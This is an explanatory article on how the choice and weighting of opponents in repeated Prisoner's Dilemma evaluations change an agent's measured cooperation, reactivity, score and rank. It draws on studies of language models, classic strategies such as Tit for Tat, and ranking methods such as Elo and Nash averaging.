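# How opponent pools shape the measured behaviour of agents in repeated games

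## Repeated games and opponent pools

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game for several rounds and can see each other's earlier moves. Researchers use such games to measure how readily an agent cooperates and how it responds to an opponent that does not. The agent being measured, called the focal agent, may be a person, a few lines of code, a trained neural network or a language model. The choice of opponents affects the result. The opponent pool consists of the opponents the focal agent meets and the weight each has in the result.

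An agent's measured cooperation can depend heavily on the opponent pool. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 language models on 38 standard games, most of them ten rounds long. In the games about cooperation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round. It cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated, and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected (made the uncooperative move). If these rates held against every opponent, the model would cooperate about 94 per cent of the time over ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. With an opponent that always defects, it would cooperate about 14 per cent of the time, mostly because of its opening move. An evaluator would therefore judge the same model friendly or hostile depending on whether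 the pool contained only cooperators or only defectors.

The two percentages are illustrative, since Affonso pooled the underlying rates over several games and many opponents. By contrast, GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model in the same data, would look hostile in either pool, because it cooperated 2.1 per cent of the time after cooperation and 1.0 per cent after defection.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

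Most of the evidence comes from one game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player's points depend on both choices and are usually 5, 3, 1 or 0. The table lists the focal agent's points first.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

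Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defects. A player therefore scores more in a single round by defecting, whatever the opponent does, but two defectors earn only 1 point each, while two cooperators would earn 3. Players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 points a round, which is also less than they would earn by cooperating every round.

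Repetition changes players' incentives because they can answer a defection in later rounds. The prisoner's dilemma was played in repeated rounds from the start. Steven Kuhn's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in succession in early 1950.

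Behaviour also depends on how long the players expect the game to last. If both know which round is last, neither can punish a defection in that round, so a purely self-interested player defects. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. Without a known last round, this argument does not apply, and cooperation can be a sensible policy for both players. But the folk theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows that stable pairs of strategies can have any share of mutual cooperation from none to all. Theory therefore does not determine what a given agent will do, so researchers have to observe its behaviour.

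Two studies can use the same opponents and still measure different things, because experiments differ in whether they tell agents how many rounds a game will last. Affonso's prompts stated the number of rounds, and the cooperation rate of Google's Gemini 3 Pro stayed above 54 per cent through round nine, then fell to zero in round ten. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), each game lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt mentions only a good chance of another round.

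### Actions and strategies

An action is what a player does in one round, either cooperate or defect. A strategy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability of each action, for every possible history of play. Each round has four possible outcomes, so in a ten-round game a player could face 349,525 different histories (one before the first round, four before the second, sixteen before the third, and so on). A single match passes through only ten of the histories that a strategy covers.

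An evaluator records actions, and many strategies can produce the same actions. Kuhn gives the example of a rule that defects unless the opponent cooperated in the fifteenth round. Against an opponent that always defects, this rule cannot be distinguished from unconditional defection, because its condition is never met.

Seven strategies recur in the research, both as test opponents and as reference points for describing agents. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The two columns on the right show how many times each strategy cooperates in ten rounds against Always Cooperate and in ten rounds against Always Defect. These counts follow directly from the definitions.

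| Strategy | Rule | Against Always Cooperate | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 10 | 10 |
| Always Defect | Defects in every round | 0 | 0 |
| Random | Cooperates with probability one half | 5 on average | 5 on average |
| Tit for Tat | Cooperates first, then copies the opponent's previous action | 10 | 1 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | As Tit for Tat, but forgives some defections | 10 | 4 on average |
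| Grim | Cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects for good | 10 | 1 |
| Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) | Cooperates first, and later whenever both players made the same move in the previous round | 10 | 5 |

Generous Tit for Tat needs a number, the probability of cooperating after a defection. The encyclopedia's formula sets it as high as possible without letting stingier strategies profit from the generosity. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 the formula gives one third, which is the value behind the table. (The main entry has 25 per cent for the same payoffs, which does not agree with its own formula.)

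Pavlov, also called win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last action after a good result (5 or 3 points) and switches after a bad one (1 or 0 points). Against Always Defect, it therefore alternates between cooperating and defecting throughout the match. Nowak and Sigmund argued for Pavlov in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), based on simulations in which strategies mutated and competed. Kuhn adds that it does poorly when there are many unconditional defectors or random players.

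A scripted opponent follows a fixed and known rule, such as one of these. A live opponent, such as a person or another language model, follows a rule that the experimenter does not fix. Current studies use both. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), four language models play ten-round matches at the payoffs given above. They play against Tit for Tat, Random, Always Cooperate and Always Defect in one arrangement, and against a second language model with a matching configuration in another.

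An advantage of scripted opponents is that the experimenter knows what the agent was responding to. When the opponent is live, both sides may be adjusting at once, and small differences can have large effects. For example, two copies of Tit for Tat cooperate in every round. If one opens with a defection, they take turns defecting for the rest of the match and the cooperation rate drops to a half, even though each still copies the other's previous move.

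### The result as a weighted average

When an evaluation reports one number for an agent, that number is usually an average over the pool:

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here m₁ is the agent's behaviour or payoff against the first opponent, m₂ is the same measure against the second, and so on. The weights w₁ to wₙ add up to one and set how much each opponent counts towards the result. The agent's rule affects only the m terms. The evaluator chooses the weights and which opponents to include.

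We can compare Random with an agent that cooperates in 90 per cent of rounds against Always Cooperate and in 10 per cent against Always Defect.

| Share of Always Cooperate in the pool | Cooperation rate of the agent | Cooperation rate of Random |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% |

The agent follows the same rule in all three rows. It seems much more cooperative than a coin toss with a friendly pool, and much less cooperative with a hostile one. In the balanced pool their results are identical, although the agent responds strongly to its opponent and the coin toss ignores it. The balance hides this difference, even though a balanced pool may seem like the fair choice. Reporting the 90 and the 10 separately would show it.

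Opponents' weights are often implicit. If every opponent plays the same number of matches of the same length, all have equal weight, and adding a near-copy of an existing opponent in effect doubles that opponent's share. Agents in the same study may also face different pools. Affonso had 16 of the 25 models, including GPT-5 Nano, play each other, copies of themselves and scripted opponents. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only scripted opponents. The headline comparison, 71.5 per cent cooperation for Claude Opus 4.6 against 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, is therefore between averages over different pools. This hardly matters for GPT-5 Nano, because on its measured rates no mixture of opponents would raise its average much above 2 per cent. But if Claude Opus 4.6's rates hold across opponents, another pool could have put its average almost anywhere between 14 and 94 per cent.

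The formula in its simple form does not apply to common measures that count only some of the rounds, such as the reciprocation rate (the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperated in the previous round) and the forgiveness rate (the same probability after a defection). When a researcher pools all rounds before computing the forgiveness rate, each opponent affects it in proportion to how often that opponent defects. If an agent forgives half the defections of a friendly opponent that defects in one round out of ten, and none from a hostile opponent that defects in nine out of ten, the simple average of the two rates is 25 per cent. The pooled rate is 5 per cent, because nine of every ten defections came from the hostile opponent.

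### Behaviour, score and rank

Changing the opponent pool can alter the behaviour that occurs, an agent's score, and its rank among other agents. These effects are separate but easy to confuse.

An agent's behaviour changes when new opponents lead it into histories it has not met before, and even friendly opponents can bring out hostility. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* describes a match between a language model and Always Cooperate. After each sentence of the model's written reasoning, the researchers estimated the probability it assigned to the opponent being an unconditional cooperator and the probability that it would defect. At round 14, once the model had settled on the correct identification, the probability of defection rose sharply. One game cannot show how common such exploitation is, but an evaluator who left out Always Cooperate, perhaps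 because it seemed too easy an opponent, could miss the behaviour altogether.

An agent's score can change with its opponents even when its behaviour doesn't. Always Defect makes the same move in every round of every match, but it earns 5 points a round against Always Cooperate and 1 point against Always Defect. Very different rules can also earn the same score. Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat both earn 3 points a round in a pool made up of cooperators.

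An agent's rank also depends on how the other agents score. Suppose Tit for Tat and Always Defect each play ten-round matches against two scripted opponents, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat averages 3 points a round against both. Always Defect averages 5 against Always Cooperate and 1.4 against Tit for Tat, which it can exploit only once. If the two opponents have equal weight, Always Defect ranks first with an average of 3.2 to Tit for Tat's 3. If Always Cooperate's share is cut to a quarter, Always Defect's average falls to 2.3 and it ranks second, even though every match plays out as before. Kuhn makes the general point that no strategy would score highest in every possible group of competitors.

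A strategy can rank first in a pool without winning a match. In *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper and colleagues repeated a large tournament 50,000 times and found that Tit for Tat did not beat a single opponent. It could not have, because it either draws by mutual cooperation or defects second. Yet it finished first in both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), strategies that excelled in Axelrod's setting often failed against a wider variety of opponents.

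Ranking agents by how much they cooperate is no more stable. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, was the exception in Affonso's data. It cooperated 14.3 per cent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2 per cent after its opponent defected. Claude Opus 4.6 was far more cooperative than Llama after an opponent's cooperation, but far less cooperative after a defection.

Interpreting any result from a repeated game therefore requires asking whether the agent reacts to what its opponent does and whether the opponent pool would reveal it. Reactivity is how far an agent's actions depend on its opponent's. Always Cooperate has none and Tit for Tat is completely reactive, but both cooperate in all ten rounds when the only opponent is Always Cooperate. A small test can also make an agent look reactive when it is not. Random ignores its opponent's moves, yet if it plays one ten-round match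 against each of two opponents, its totals will differ by four or more cooperative moves about 12 per cent of the time.

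## Theory: how reactivity is defined and which opponents reveal it

Reactivity has an exact value for last-move strategies, the simplest kind, which depend only on the opponent's previous move. It is r = p − q, where p is the probability of cooperating after the opponent cooperates (the reciprocation rate) and q is the probability of cooperating after the opponent defects (the forgiveness rate). Fully describing such a strategy also requires the probability of cooperating in the first round, which matters in short matches but usually doesn't affect the long-run average.

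### The square of last-move strategies

Both p and q lie between 0 and 1, so each last-move strategy is a point in a square. The four corners are the deterministic strategies. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) uses this square to map which strategies become common in simulated populations.

| Strategy | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
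| Always Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Anti-Tit for Tat | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A contrarian agent cooperates more after a defection than after cooperation, so its r is negative. The extreme case is Anti-Tit for Tat, which does the opposite of whatever the opponent did last. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) includes it among the deterministic rules. Llama 3.3 70B is slightly contrarian by Affonso's figures, with an r of about −0.08.

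Non-reactive agents lie on the diagonal from Always Defect to Always Cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) call r the degree of reciprocity and point out that it is 0 for both of these strategies. An agent with zero reactivity can therefore have any level of cooperation. High reactivity restricts p and q much more. If r is 0.9, p must be at least 0.9 and q at most 0.1.

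### What one opponent's average reveals

Take an opponent that cooperates at a constant rate c, whatever the agent does. In a share c of rounds the agent is responding to cooperation, and in the remaining share, 1 − c, to defection. Its long-run cooperation rate x is therefore

x = cp + (1 − c)q = q + rc

Plotted against c, the agent's cooperation rate is a straight line that starts at q and has slope r. Two opponents with different constant cooperation rates are enough to find q and r. If an agent cooperates 80 per cent of the time with an opponent that cooperates 90 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of the time with one that cooperates 10 per cent of the time, then r is (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, q is 0.35 and p is 0.85.

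An agent's average cooperation rate against one opponent is not enough to determine both p and q. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time (c = 0.5), Tit for Tat cooperates at the rate 0 + 1 × 0.5 and a coin-flipper at the rate 0.5 + 0 × 0.5, so both cooperate 50 per cent of the time. Anti-Tit for Tat does too, as does every other agent whose p and q add up to one.

An evaluator could tell these agents apart from their individual moves, though not from their averages. Tit for Tat repeats the opponent's previous move every time, and a coin-flipper does so half the time. In a ten-round match, a coin-flipper has a one in 512 chance of repeating the opponent's previous move in all nine rounds after the first. The opponent was therefore adequate, and the evaluator lost the information by averaging the moves.

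The constant rate also affects how precisely an evaluator can measure each probability. If an opponent cooperates 90 per cent of the time, only about one response in ten follows a defection and can be used to estimate q. If q is near one half, an evaluator needs about 25 defections to estimate it with a standard error of 0.1, which takes about 250 responses, or 28 ten-round matches.

### When the opponent also reacts

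If both players use last-move strategies, each one's cooperation rate depends on the other's. Writing the opponent's values with a prime, the two rates must satisfy

x = q + rx′ and x′ = q′ + r′x

Putting the second equation into the first gives x = q + rq′ + rr′x, and solving for x gives

x = (q + rq′) / (1 − rr′)

The result holds whenever |rr′| < 1. Tkadlec and colleagues state it as a lemma, and *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level* (2010) credits it to Nowak and Sigmund (1989, 1990).

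For example, an agent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2 cooperates 90 per cent of the time with Always Cooperate and 20 per cent with Always Defect. The formula gives 81 per cent with Generous Tit for Tat and 67 per cent with a copy of itself. Self-play also magnifies small differences. With q fixed at 0.1, lowering p from 0.98 to 0.93 reduces an agent's cooperation by 5 percentage points against Always Cooperate, but by about 24 points against a copy of itself (from 83 to 59 per cent).

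For last-move agents, a pool that contains both Tit for Tat and self-play measures the same long-run quantity twice. Tit for Tat copies the agent's moves, so its cooperation rate ends up equal to the agent's, and the formula reduces to x = q / (1 − r). Self-play gives the same expression because two copies of an agent also have equal rates. These opponents also don't help to distinguish agents whose p and q add up to one. For example, an agent with p = 0.9 and q = 0.1 and a coin-flipper both cooperate half the time with Random, with Tit for Tat and with themselves. Against Always Defect, the first agent cooperates 10 per cent of the time and the coin-flipper 50 per cent.

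The formula is undefined when two copies of Tit for Tat meet, because rr′ is then 1 and the expression becomes zero divided by zero. The outcome then depends entirely on the players' opening moves. Tkadlec and colleagues assign this case a rate of one half. Wolfe and Plotkin avoid it by keeping all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, which amounts to assuming that players occasionally make mistakes. At those limits the formula gives 50 per cent for two near-copies of Tit for Tat. Tit for Tat therefore cooperates perfectly with itself only if neither copy ever makes a mistake.

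Using many more opponents does not solve the problem if the evaluator still reports one average. *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) averages an agent's results over opponents drawn uniformly from all last-move strategies, which is about as broad as a pool of this type can be. Tit for Tat and a coin-flipper both average 50 per cent cooperation against this pool. This follows from a symmetry that Tkadlec and colleagues use in a related proof. Swapping the labels "cooperate" and "defect" turns an opponent (p′, q′) into an equally likely opponent (1 − q′, 1 − p′), but leaves an agent unchanged if its p and q add up to one. Such an agent's cooperation rates against the two opponents therefore average 50 per cent.

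### Rules that use the agent's own last move

Grim and Pavlov depend on the agent's own last move as well as the opponent's, so they are not last-move strategies. Baek and colleagues describe memory-one strategies like these with four probabilities of cooperating: after mutual cooperation, after cooperating against a defector, after defecting against a cooperator, and after mutual defection. In that order, Tit for Tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), Grim is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Pavlov is (1, 0, 0, 1). Only four of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies are last-move strategies.

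The table shows the long-run cooperation rates of four strategies against three scripted opponents. They follow from the rules, assuming that nobody makes mistakes.

| | Never defects | Always defects | Defects once, then always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always Cooperate** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Tit for Tat** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Grim** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Pavlov** | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The four strategies respond differently to a single defection. Always Cooperate keeps cooperating, Tit for Tat defects once and then returns to cooperation, and Grim defects for the rest of the game. Pavlov switches to defection and keeps defecting, because it earns 5 points once its opponent has gone back to cooperating.

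The opponent that never defects separates none of the four strategies. Always Defect separates all except Tit for Tat and Grim, and the opponent that defects once separates those two. If these four are the only candidates, an evaluator can therefore leave out the opponent that never defects. But that opponent is necessary if the agent might also be an unconditional defector, because Grim and an unconditional defector both have a long-run cooperation rate of zero against the other two opponents.

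With the individual moves, one short match can replace all three columns. If the opponent defects in rounds one and two and cooperates in round three, then over the first four rounds Always Cooperate plays CCCC (C for cooperate, D for defect), Tit for Tat CDDC, Grim CDDD, Pavlov CDCC and an unconditional defector DDDD. One match is enough to tell these five apart because they are all deterministic. Generous Tit for Tat, which forgives a third of defections at random, would also play CDDC in four matches out of nine.

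### Longer memory and learning during a match

Some strategies respond to the opponent's last two or more moves, as studied in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024). Tit for Two Tats defects only after two defections in a row, and Two Tits for Tat cooperates only after two cooperative moves in a row. Both have the same long-run rates as Tit for Tat in the table above (1, 0 and 1). An opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting distinguishes all three strategies, because Tit for Two Tats then always cooperates, Tit for Tat cooperates half the time, and Two Tits for Tat never cooperates.

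Glynatsi and colleagues use such opponents to test whether an agent's strategy is a partner, a narrower question than which strategy it has. A partner is never the first to defect, and no opponent can earn more against it than by cooperating fully. The analysis is mainly of the donation game, a simple Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means paying a cost to give the other player a larger benefit. If a strategy depends only on the opponent's last two moves and cooperates when both were cooperative, the only deviations that need checking are strict alternation and unconditional defection. Tit for Two Tats passes against unconditional defection but fails against alternation, because the alternating player pays the cost of cooperating only half the time and still receives the benefit every round.

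For rules based on three moves, five such checks are enough, all of them fixed sequences of moves. The opponent doesn't need to react, because the agent ignores its own past moves and those moves can't help the opponent predict it. Glynatsi and colleagues add that the general Prisoner's Dilemma requires more conditions than the donation game.

An agent may also change gradually over a match. *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games* (McAvoy and Nowak, 2019) defines reactive learning strategies, in which the agent adjusts its current probability of cooperating after each of the opponent's moves. For example, an agent might start with a probability of 1 and move it a tenth of the way towards 1 each time the opponent cooperates and towards 0 each time the opponent defects. Against Always Defect, its probabilities would be 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on.

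Match length strongly affects how forgiving such an agent appears. In ten rounds against Always Defect, it cooperates about 6.5 times on average and has a measured forgiveness rate of 61 per cent. In a hundred rounds, it cooperates about 10 times and the forgiveness rate falls to 9 per cent. In a study with ten-round matches, it would look similar to a very generous version of Tit for Tat, although its cooperation with a persistent defector eventually disappears. Its response to cooperation also depends on earlier moves. After nine defections, one cooperative move raises its probability of cooperating only from 0.39 to 0.45.

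McAvoy and Nowak show that each memory-one rule has a corresponding learning strategy with linear adjustments. The range of payoffs that opponents can produce against the learning strategy is never wider than against the memory-one rule, and it may be narrower.

When agents learn between matches, the pool in which an agent learned can also shape the rule that an evaluator later measures. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, 2,500 last-move players repeatedly adjusted p and q in the direction that most increased their average payoff against the whole population. Cooperating more with any one opponent raises a player's payoff if the opponent's r exceeds the ratio of the cost of cooperation to its benefit, because each extra cooperative move raises the opponent's own cooperation by r. The population converged on Always Defect when all the players learned at the same speed, but approached Generous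 Tit for Tat when their speeds varied enough.

### Two errors in reading a record

It is an error to call an agent non-reactive when every opponent in the pool made the same move in every round. Suppose an evaluator tests Tit for Tat against Always Cooperate, Grim, Pavlov, Generous Tit for Tat and another Tit for Tat. None of these opponents defects first, so all five matches produce the same history of mutual cooperation. The evaluator measures p as 100 per cent but has no data for q, and so cannot calculate r.

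The important property of a pool is its coverage, the range of histories it makes the focal agent face. Coverage depends on the agent as well as the pool. If an agent defected in the first round, Always Cooperate would keep cooperating and Grim would defect permanently, so the same five opponents would produce different histories from those a cooperative agent would face. To see how a cooperative agent handles defection, an evaluator needs an opponent that defects without provocation.

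Even with good coverage, a small sample can hide a reaction. With 20 responses to cooperation and 20 to defection, the standard error of r can be as high as 0.16. An agent with a true reactivity of 0.3 could easily produce an estimate that an evaluator cannot distinguish from zero.

A second error is to calculate a single q from defections that came in different histories. Tit for Two Tats always cooperates after an isolated defection and always defects after a repeated one. Its measured q is 50 per cent if half of the defections it meets are isolated and 90 per cent if nine in ten are, but neither number describes the rule, because the rule involves no chance.

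This can distort r enough to change its sign, as it does for Pavlov. In long matches against Always Cooperate and Always Defect, Pavlov cooperates after every cooperative move and after half the defections, so its measured r is about +0.5. If the opponent that defects once replaces Always Cooperate, Pavlov defects after almost every cooperative move and its measured r is about −0.5. The same change lowers Grim's r from 1 to 0. A negative r, like Llama 3.3 70B's, therefore does not by itself establish that an agent follows a contrarian rule. Splitting the responses by the agent's own previous move would solve the problem for Pavlov and Grim, but not for rules with longer memories.

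Reactive opponents can also make an agent appear reactive when it is not. An agent that simply alternates between cooperation and defection ignores its opponent. Yet against Tit for Tat, from the third round onwards, it cooperates exactly when the opponent has just cooperated, so its measured r is 1. This happens because Tit for Tat's last move copied the agent's move from two rounds earlier, and an alternating agent repeats its move every two rounds. Opponents whose moves do not depend on the agent's avoid this confusion, unless their moves follow a pattern that happens to match the agent's.

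### Why no finite test can identify every strategy

An evaluator can identify a strategy only by assuming something about it. If the evaluator assumes that the agent uses a last-move rule, two opponents that cooperate at different constant rates are enough. For a memory-one rule, the matches must contain each of the four outcomes of a round often enough to estimate the agent's probability of cooperating after it.

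Without such an assumption, no finite pool with finite matches is sufficient to fully identify an agent's strategy. For any such test, we can define a second agent that behaves identically in every history the first agent faced and differently in all others. The two agents have different strategies but would have produced the same results. Adding opponents or rounds tests more histories but never all of them, because a strategy also covers matches longer than any in the test.

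An evaluator could in principle establish everything a deterministic agent does in the first ten rounds by running 512 matches, because the agent's moves depend only on the opponent's first nine moves, which can come in 512 sequences. Covering the first twenty rounds would take 524,288 matches. If the agent chooses at random, the evaluator must also revisit each history many times and can only estimate the probability of each move.

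A random opponent covers short patterns well, but some agents limit what it can reveal. Grim cooperates with a coin-flipper for two rounds on average and then defects for the rest of the match, so further rounds reveal almost nothing about how it behaves while cooperation lasts. Many short matches would be more informative than a few long ones.

Researchers can also vary one opponent systematically. *Fingerprint*, a page in the Axelrod software library's documentation, describes a method in which a strategy plays a known probe with added noise. The noisy probe cooperates with probability x, defects with probability y and otherwise follows its usual rule. The method maps the strategy's expected score over all values of x and y. If the probe is Tit for Tat and x + y is below 1, the noisy versions are last-move opponents with p = 1 − y and q = x, and they fill the half of the square where r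 is positive.

A small pool of opponents can fully answer some questions about payoffs. McAvoy and Nowak proved that if an agent uses a memory-one rule whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1, its matches against 11 particular opponents determine the full range of long-run payoff pairs possible across all opponents. They also report that no smaller subset of the 11 is enough for all games and strategies.

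Studies of people show that assuming simple rules can be reasonable but also risky. In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had people specify their strategies directly, and most of these were Always Defect, Tit for Tat or Grim. Statistical methods recovered the strategies fairly well from round-by-round choices. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data in a Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, participants tried to work out strategies from records of play. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, participants tended to infer one that punishes defection. Evaluators with the same tendency would infer Tit for Tat or Grim from records that fit other rules equally well.

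### The class of opponents as part of the standard

Judging whether an agent learns well involves a similar choice. Powers and Shoham (2004), in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed that anyone who evaluates a learning algorithm should name the class of opponents for which it is meant to perform best. Their standard has three requirements, each of which the algorithm must meet to within a small margin, with high probability and after a reasonable number of rounds:

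- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent in the chosen class, the algorithm earns as much on average as the best response to that opponent.
- **Compatibility:** in self-play, it earns at least as much as in the worst Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. (In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.)
- **Safety:** against any opponent at all, it earns at least the security value, the most that a player can guarantee whatever the other does.

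Powers and Shoham were responding to standards that either restricted the opponents without saying so or ignored their reactions. One established criterion, universal consistency, requires an algorithm to do at least as well as the best fixed response to the moves its opponent actually made, treating those moves as given. They note that against Tit for Tat, an algorithm could satisfy the criterion only by always defecting, even though cooperating would have led Tit for Tat to cooperate too.

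Their theorem covers only stationary opponents, which choose from the same probabilities in every round regardless of what has happened. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are the non-reactive opponents with a constant rate c, and the best response to all of them is to defect every time. Always Defect therefore satisfies targeted optimality for this class. If the class also includes Tit for Tat, Always Defect fails, because it earns 1 point a round against it in the long run, where steady cooperation would earn 3. Tit for Tat fails for the stationary class because it earns 3 points a round against Always Cooperate, where a defector would earn 5.

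Powers and Shoham also ran a tournament over a large collection of games, in which each pair of algorithms played for 200,000 rounds. All the adaptive learners did equally well against the four stationary opponents. Their performance diverged against opponents that were also adapting, so a pool of only stationary opponents could not have ranked them.

The class of opponents has to be explicit because no algorithm can be optimal against every opponent. Suppose an agent could face either Grim or an opponent that cooperates for good if the agent defects in the first round and otherwise defects for good. The best response to Grim begins with cooperation, and the best response to the other opponent begins with defection. The agent has to make its first move before it has any evidence about which one it faces, and it cannot undo a wrong choice, however quickly it learns.

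*A General Criterion and an Algorithmic Framework for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and colleagues, 2007) later added algorithms for adaptive opponents with bounded memory. This is a much wider class, but someone still has to choose the memory bound. Outside the chosen class and self-play, only the safety requirement applies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that requirement is at most 1 point a round, which any agent can secure by always defecting.

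## Theory: how the weighting of opponents changes scores and rankings

Once an evaluator has chosen a class of opponents, the weight of each one can still decide which agent ranks first. Suppose a pool contains a share a of Always Cooperate, a share t of Tit for Tat and a share d of Always Defect, and matches are so long that the opening moves hardly matter. At payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average scores per round are

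Always Defect: 5a + t + d

Tit for Tat: 3a + 3t + d

Always Defect's score minus Tit for Tat's is 2a − 2t, where a is the share of Always Cooperate in the pool and t is the share of Tit for Tat. Always Defect therefore ranks higher exactly when a exceeds t. In a pool of 30 per cent Always Cooperate, 20 per cent Tit for Tat and 50 per cent Always Defect, Always Defect scores 2.2 points and Tit for Tat scores 2.0. Swapping the first two shares lowers Always Defect's score to 1.8 and leaves Tit for Tat's at 2.0, which reverses their ranking.

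The share of defectors has no effect on this ranking because both agents earn 1 point a round against a defector. In general, the ranking of two agents depends only on the opponents against which they score differently, and these vary from pair to pair. The share of defectors does affect whether Always Cooperate outranks Always Defect. Always Cooperate scores 3a + 3t, so it ranks higher only when 2t exceeds 2a + d.

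Short matches shift the boundary in favour of Always Defect, because the one round in which it exploits Tit for Tat makes up a larger share of the match. Over ten rounds against each other, Always Defect averages 1.4 points per round and Tit for Tat averages 0.9, so Always Defect leads whenever 2a + 0.1d exceeds 1.6t. It wins in a pool split equally between Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat, where long matches would produce a tie.

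### Copies of the same opponent

When every entry in a pool counts equally, adding one more copy of a strategy already in the pool can reverse a ranking. If the pool has three copies of Always Cooperate and three of Tit for Tat, Always Defect and Tit for Tat tie in long matches. A fourth copy of Always Cooperate puts Always Defect ahead. New entrants to a tournament can shift its ranking in the same way.

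Copies can also create a ranking where there should be none. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. All three average zero. The table shows what happens when a second copy of C enters and draws with the first.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against the other C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |
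| **B** | −1 | | +1 | +1 | +1/3 |
| **Each C** | +1 | −1 | | 0 | 0 |

B now seems the best of the three and A the worst, only because C, which B beats, appears twice. With nine copies of C, the averages would be +0.8 for B and −0.8 for A.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, has the same weakness. It gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) give an example in which agent A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent of the time and A beats C 90 per cent of the time. When the data include ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63 per cent of the time.

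### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed Nash averaging to remove the effect of copies. It derives the opponents' weights from the results themselves, in four steps:

1. Convert each pair's win rate p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). This is zero for an even match and positive for the favourite.
2. Treat the resulting table as a new game, in which two players each choose a mix of agents. Each player's payoff is the average log-odds of its own mix against the other's.
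3. Find a mix that no other mix beats on average. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
4. Score each agent by its average log-odds against that mix.

In the cycle of A, B and C, the method gives each agent a weight of one third. When a second C enters, the two copies split C's third equally, so every agent still scores zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding copies never changes the scores.

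The scores still depend on which distinct agents enter. If one agent beats all the others, it receives all the weight, and every other agent's score shows only how it does against that one opponent. A tiny change in the results can also change a score a lot. In an example from the same paper, the first agent beats the second, and the second beats the third, each by log-odds of 1 + ε, while the third beats the first by 1 − 2ε. When ε is below one half, all three score zero. Just above one half, the first agent beats both others and takes all the weight, so the second agent's score drops from 0 to −1.5, equivalent to an 18 per cent chance of winning.

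A more serious limitation for repeated games is that Nash averaging works only in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum. An evaluator could make it so by scoring each match as the difference between the players' points, but the score would then measure a player's lead over its opponent instead of the points it earns. In ten-round matches, Always Defect outscores Always Cooperate by 5 points a round and Tit for Tat by 0.5. Always Defect would therefore receive all the weight and rank first, whatever the shares in the pool. Two copies of Tit for Tat each earn 3 points a round when they play each other, but both would score zero because their points are equal.

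If the evaluator keeps the original points, the game has more than one equilibrium. Among Always Defect, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate, no player gains by switching strategy when everyone plays Always Defect or when everyone plays Tit for Tat. The ranking of Always Defect and Tit for Tat depends on which of these equilibria the evaluator chooses as the opponent pool. In ten-round matches, Always Defect averages 1 point per round and Tit for Tat 0.9 against a pool of Always Defect players, but Always Defect averages 1.4 and Tit for Tat 3 against a pool of Tit for Tat players.

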